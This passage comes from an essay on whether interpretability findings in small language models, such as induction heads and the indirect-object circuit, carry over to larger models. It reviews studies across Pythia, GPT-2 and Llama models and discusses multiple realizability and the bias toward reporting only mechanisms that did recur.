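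Their charge of redundancy seems too strong. The human data show how people process aflatoxin, but only the rat experiments show that processing it this way leads to cancer. The warning about unsuspected mechanisms is harder to answer, because a comparison of selected stages can't reveal a route that bypasses them. Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms sometimes helps, often by giving a reason *not* to extrapolate. The drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on adults up to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks it down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have predicted the danger.

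### What a test on the large model settles

Neural networks are much easier to examine than people. Anyone who has a large model's parameters and enough computing power can run it on any input, record its attention weights and remove its attention heads. The test on repeated random tokens takes only a few runs. Whether such a test justifies extrapolating from small models without circular reasoning, or makes the extrapolation unnecessary, depends on what a researcher wants to conclude.

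Researchers can test directly whether a large model has induction heads in the 2022 sense, so they don't need to extrapolate from small ones. The definition refers only to where a head attends and what it writes, and researchers can measure both in the large model. Without the earlier work on two-layer models, they would have had little reason to feed a model the same random tokens twice and check its attention one position after each match. But once the measurement exists, the small models add almost nothing to the evidence that a large model has these heads.

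The test provides less evidence about the circuit behind the heads. In Steel's terms, the attention pattern is a late stage through which earlier ones must act. A different pattern in the large model would reveal an earlier difference, but the same pattern doesn't guarantee that the earlier stages are the same. GPT-2's position-based circuit can pass the test as easily as the one that uses previous-token heads. Which circuit the model uses matters a lot for predicting the damage from removing the previous-token heads, but not for predicting whether the model will continue a repeated string.

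In 2022, the claim about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning relied more heavily on small models than any other claim about them. Olsson and colleagues had ablated heads in small models, found the same attention pattern and the same early gain in in-context learning in large ones, and inferred a similar contribution. This is close to comparative process tracing, since they compared what was easy to measure and inferred what was hard to measure. The inference ran into the problem that Howick and colleagues describe, because larger models also had function-vector heads, which a test for induction can't detect. Ablation later showed that few-shot accuracy depends more on those heads than on induction heads. Once researchers had ablated heads in the larger models, they no longer needed the small ones to estimate the induction heads' contribution.

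Extrapolation is still necessary for models that outsiders can't inspect and for models that nobody has trained yet. An outside researcher can test whether a closed model continues a repeated random sequence, but can't see which heads are responsible. The best argument that future models will have induction heads is that researchers have found them in transformers of many sizes and have a reason to expect them again, since the architecture allows them and they help predict ordinary text.

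A partly trained model is an intermediate case. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that in three models with about a billion parameters, induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 0.3 to 2% of the training tokens. A developer could therefore look for them before paying for most of a training run, but the result would be a poor guide to which heads the fully trained model relies on.

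### One function, different structures

In philosophy of mind, multiple realizability is the idea that quite different structures can carry out the same function. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch, for example, both keep time. Someone who knows only pendulum clocks can correctly predict what the watch will show in an hour, but will wrongly expect it to stop when laid on its side.

A small model and a large one may perform the same function with different parts. In that case, predictions about inputs and outputs may carry over from the small model to the large one, but predictions about the effect of removing a part may not.

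For example, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that small networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms for it. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 7 + 8 = 3. Two simple procedures show how the algorithms can differ. The numbers sit on a circle, 30 degrees apart, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240.

- One procedure adds the angles. The sum is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is the position of 3.
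- The other takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies in the direction of 225 degrees, and doubles that angle. This also gives 450 degrees, and so 3.

The procedures differ when the two numbers are opposite, such as 2 and 8. The midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the second procedure needs extra information. A researcher who checked only for right answers couldn't tell which procedure a network used. A better test would measure the network's confidence when the numbers are nearly opposite.

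Networks can also differ when only their random starting values change. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained GPT-2-style models with up to 124 million parameters in 26 configurations, repeating the training 50 times for each of the smaller configurations and five times for the largest. They matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1.

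In a model with eight layers, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models diverged more in their middle layers. A version of the training algorithm that handles weight decay differently made the heads more consistent, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how much they vary. The method tends to overstate similarity because it always takes the best match available. It could also understate similarity because it compares only attention patterns, and two heads with different patterns may still contribute to the same result.

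*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found harmless differences of this kind in circuits extracted from Pythia models under five input conditions. By its measure, the core common to all five circuits retained 71% of the accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model, falling steadily with size to 14% at 1.4 billion. The study attributes this decline to redundancy, meaning that a larger model offers more routes for the same computation and the search algorithm picks a different one each time. Two results count against the alternative explanation that large models use a different mechanism for each kind of input. Connections found under only one condition also worked under others, and a looser core, made up of connections common to at least three conditions, recovered nearly all the missing accuracy in models with 160 million or more parameters.

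Circuits aren't always interchangeable, even within one model. Researchers score a circuit by its faithfulness, which compares the model's performance when only the circuit works normally with its performance when everything does:

faithfulness = (circuit only − everything corrupted) / (full model − everything corrupted)

A circuit's faithfulness is the share of a model's performance that it recovers when only the circuit receives the right input. If a model's score falls from 3 to −1 when every component receives misleading input, and rises to 2 when the circuit alone receives the right input, the circuit recovers three of the four lost points, so its faithfulness is 3/4. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured faithfulness across different versions of the same task. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to track which items belonged together, a circuit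 found on one version of the prompt had a faithfulness of 39% on another version, compared with 93% for the circuit found on that second version. Across the tasks and models tested, circuits for variants of one task shared on average 30 to 66% of their most important connections.

Low overlap between two circuits can mean that a model has several ways to produce the same result, or that researchers have given one name to two different computations. Moving a circuit from one setting to the other and measuring what it still achieves helps distinguish these cases.

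### Four tasks in models of different sizes

The broadest comparison of circuits across model sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied four tasks in the Pythia models:

| Task | Example in the same style | Expected next word |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When Ana and Ben reached the market, Ben handed a coin to | Ana |
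| Gendered pronoun | Peter plays the violin very well, doesn't | he |
| Greater-than | The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or higher |
| Subject–verb agreement | The lamps near the door | are |

They tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion parameters and looked for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. At each of the 154 checkpoints, they estimated how much every connection between components mattered, then searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The results for circuits were:

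| | During training | Across model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | stable once formed (indirect object task) | similar from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Types of head | much the same | much the same, but the 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate-token heads |
| Individual heads | some lost their role and others took over | no fixed counterparts |
| Time of formation | early | at similar numbers of tokens |
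| Size of the circuit | sometimes fluctuated a lot | larger in larger models (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9) |

The circuit for the indirect object task is the best understood. In the example above, induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "Ben" has occurred twice. Another group of heads uses this information to keep the name-mover heads from attending to "Ben", so they copy "Ana" instead. Copy suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name.

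Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm stayed the same by measuring how much of each step's effect passed through the expected heads. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This is good evidence that the expected heads are the main route, but for some steps a good part of the effect may have come from other components.

The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, another head also took over from the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week. The model's performance hardly changed, so testing only its answers would not have revealed either replacement.

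The heads formed at similar points in training across model sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models, and name-mover heads at 2 to 8 billion. On the indirect object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at a speed closer to the 160-million-parameter model's. All Pythia models share the same batch and context size, so these results don't show that the heads would form at the same point under other settings.

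Tigges and colleagues recognise that four simple tasks in one family of models provide limited evidence. They chose tasks that small models could do, and think harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, ran a similar comparison on previous-token heads, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. In every run, strong attention to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the number of updates explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher scores. The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. Trott measured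 attention on short stories and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions.

Trott's paper also distinguishes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. The mechanisms may perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, or lie in the same region of the space of possible weights. Trott considers induction heads promising on the first four. Function and timing have better support than position and connections. Similar position seems doubtful because the heads' position changes with model size, and similar connections seem doubtful because the 2022 definition doesn't require a previous-token head.

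### Circuits in larger models and in other families

Circuit studies of very large models are still rare. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) write in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that most circuit studies use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A well-known exception is the study by Lieberum and colleagues (2023) of the circuit for multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that mechanisms persist across models.

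The Chinchilla study shows that researchers can find a circuit by working directly on a model of that size. It would support extrapolating from small models to large ones only if someone had first described the circuit in a small model and then found the predicted parts in Chinchilla. Small models can't provide that starting point for tasks they can't do.

Shao and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether a small model's circuit helps to locate a larger one's. They scored every attention head and MLP block in the small model by its importance to a task, then multiplied this list of scores by a matrix W to predict the scores in the larger model:

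predicted scores in the larger model = scores in the small model × W

They trained W on five tasks by repeatedly intervening on the larger model, then used it to predict the circuit for a sixth. They evaluated each prediction by keeping more and more of the top-ranked components and averaging the faithfulness over all circuit sizes. From Llama-3 1B to Llama-3 3B, the results were:

| How the larger model's components were ranked | Average score over six tasks |
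|---|---|
| Random mapping from the small model | 0.25 |
| Direct measurement in the larger model | 0.38 |
| Prediction from the small model, with the tested task left out of training | 0.44 |

The small model's scores contained useful information, because scrambling them lowered the result on every task. The predictions' apparent advantage over direct measurement is less impressive, because direct measurement was a weak baseline on the two arithmetic tasks. It scored 0.26 and 0.25 there, about the same as a random mapping. On the two sets of school science questions, direct measurement did better than the predictions. The predictions also got worse as the size gap grew, and they were much less successful for Qwen-2.5 models.

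This method is a fair example of how to avoid the extrapolator's circle. Researchers use what they have learned about the larger model on some tasks to justify carrying over a circuit for another, so they don't need to know the answer in advance. But because they have to train W on the larger model itself, they can't use the method to predict the circuits of a model that doesn't exist yet.

Carrying a circuit over to another model family is harder than carrying it over to a larger model in the same family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* found that the circuits for tasks combining several operations differed between architectures at about a billion parameters. If they also differ at 70 billion and beyond, the paper argues, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would reveal little about GPT-4 or Claude, and researchers would have to analyse each model separately. The paper also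 suggests that broader regularities may hold within a class of models. For instance, mixture-of-experts models might all build such circuits around previous-token heads, but this idea came from OLMoE and remains a guess about the others.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two models of program code tested on two programming languages. Both models had dedicated circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts in different layers, and the circuits built up differently from layer to layer. Two models are too few to show whether the training text, the architecture or the starting weights caused these differences.

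### Five possible conditions for success

Trott suggests that induction heads recur partly because their function is so close to what language models are trained to do. A model has to predict the next token, and earlier sequences of tokens are an obvious source of help. Other features of the case may matter too. The following list is a proposal based on the evidence about induction heads and other circuits, not an established set of criteria:

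1. Models of every relevant size meet the mechanism's architectural requirements.
2. All natural text rewards the mechanism.
3. The mechanism forms early in training.
4. Researchers can detect it without reading the weights.
5. It noticeably changes an aggregate quantity, such as the average loss.

The architectural condition explains why the inference fails for one-layer models. Among deeper models, it does little to distinguish circuits that carry over from those that don't, because a larger transformer of the same design can usually implement any circuit that a smaller one can, including circuits it never learns. The condition is more useful for comparing different designs, such as GPT-2 and models that encode position differently.

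The second condition, that natural text rewards copying, has the best experimental support. Induction heads didn't form when the text had too few repeated pairs, and they barely formed in the Hapax model, which got no reward for copying. A larger model trained on similar text would also be rewarded for copying, but the reward would be the same whichever circuit did it. In modular addition, for example, a network is rewarded equally for right answers whether it adds angles or takes midpoints. The second condition is therefore a good reason to expect copying in a larger model, but a much weaker reason to expect the same circuit.

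A rare task may also have a predictable circuit if the model can assemble it from common parts. Sentences about who handed a coin to whom can't make up much of a model's training text, but the circuit for the indirect object task appears in several Pythia models. Its parts, such as heads that detect or copy repeated names, are useful in many other sentences.

A mechanism can exist in larger models without forming early in training. Function-vector heads form much later than induction heads, yet models with 70 billion parameters have them too. Early formation also doesn't ensure that a mechanism will last, since the name-mover head in Pythia-160M formed early and later lost its role. Early formation mainly helps in practice, because researchers can observe the mechanism in many short training runs and check a forecast about a large model long before its training ends. The third condition is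 therefore important for studying when a mechanism forms, but less so for predicting whether it will form.

Being able to measure a mechanism without examining the weights affects what researchers can confirm, not what a model learns. The prefix-matching score let researchers compare dozens of models, whereas a circuit that has to be traced by hand may be just as widespread without anyone knowing. But a convenient measure can pick out the wrong components. Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B by how consistently they represent a concept across prompt formats, and separately by how much they influence the answer. The top 20 heads in the two rankings did not overlap. A score based on attention or representations therefore needs support from an ablation or a similar intervention.

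A mechanism's effect on the average loss helps researchers notice it more than it makes the mechanism likely to recur in other models. The bump in the loss curve was the first clue to the phase change. The circuit for the indirect object task has similar main steps across the Pythia sizes, though no one would expect it to produce such a bump. In modular addition, the task accounts for the entire loss, yet different networks learn different algorithms. Aggregate measures can also mislead, because different mechanisms may produce the same token-loss difference at different model sizes.

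The first two conditions give reasons to expect a mechanism in a larger model, and the third helps predict when it will appear. The last two mostly determine whether anyone will notice the mechanism and be able to confirm it. If that is right, induction heads may be exceptional more because their recurrence is easy to see than because they recur.

These cases don't show how much each condition matters, because induction heads satisfy all five and most of the comparison cases differ from them in several respects. A better test would compare induction heads with mechanisms that differ from them in only one condition. For example, researchers could look for a mechanism that helps predict all kinds of text and forms early but has no visible effect on the loss, and check whether it recurs as reliably as induction heads do.

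### The mechanisms that did not recur

Induction heads are a popular example of a mechanism that carries over to larger models because they did carry over. No one seems to have published a count of the mechanisms that researchers found in small models and then failed to find in large ones.

Suppose researchers have described 30 mechanisms in small models, and six of them also occur in large ones. Later papers cite only those six, because people who study large models have little interest in mechanisms that exist only in toy models. A reader of those papers would see six successes and no failures, although the success rate is one in five. Even very thorough evidence for one of the six would not help the reader estimate that rate.

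Some of the other circuits that carry over also use induction heads, which are part of the circuit for the indirect object task and support the greater-than task. When those circuits recur in another Pythia model, it is partly because induction heads recur. The other two tasks in the study by Tigges and colleagues depend mostly on MLP layers, so they are better evidence about other mechanisms, but the study analysed their algorithms in less detail.

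The choice of tasks adds a further bias. Tigges and colleagues needed tasks that small models could perform and that other researchers had already analysed. Both requirements favour simple mechanisms that people know how to find. Bali and colleagues criticise the field more generally for studying single heads without showing that they are representative. The available models aren't a random sample either because, as Trott points out, companies and research groups build them for their own purposes and often with similar designs.

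Failures to carry over would be hard to count. If researchers can't find a mechanism in a large model, it may be absent, the test may be unsuitable, or the model may have spread the same function over more components. The count also depends on whether the same circuit has to recur or only the same function, since GPT-2's second route to induction would have the same function but not the same circuit.

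Researchers could reduce the problem by listing small-model mechanisms before looking at any larger model. For each one, they would state which behaviour, type of head or connection they expect to find, and which result would count against it. They would then publish every result, including the negative ones. Barez and colleagues describe growing demand for claims that others can falsify and reproduce, and such a list would meet it. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as suitable families for comparing models. But Pythia's largest model has 12 billion parameters, so researchers would still have to extrapolate any success rate measured on Pythia to the largest models in use.
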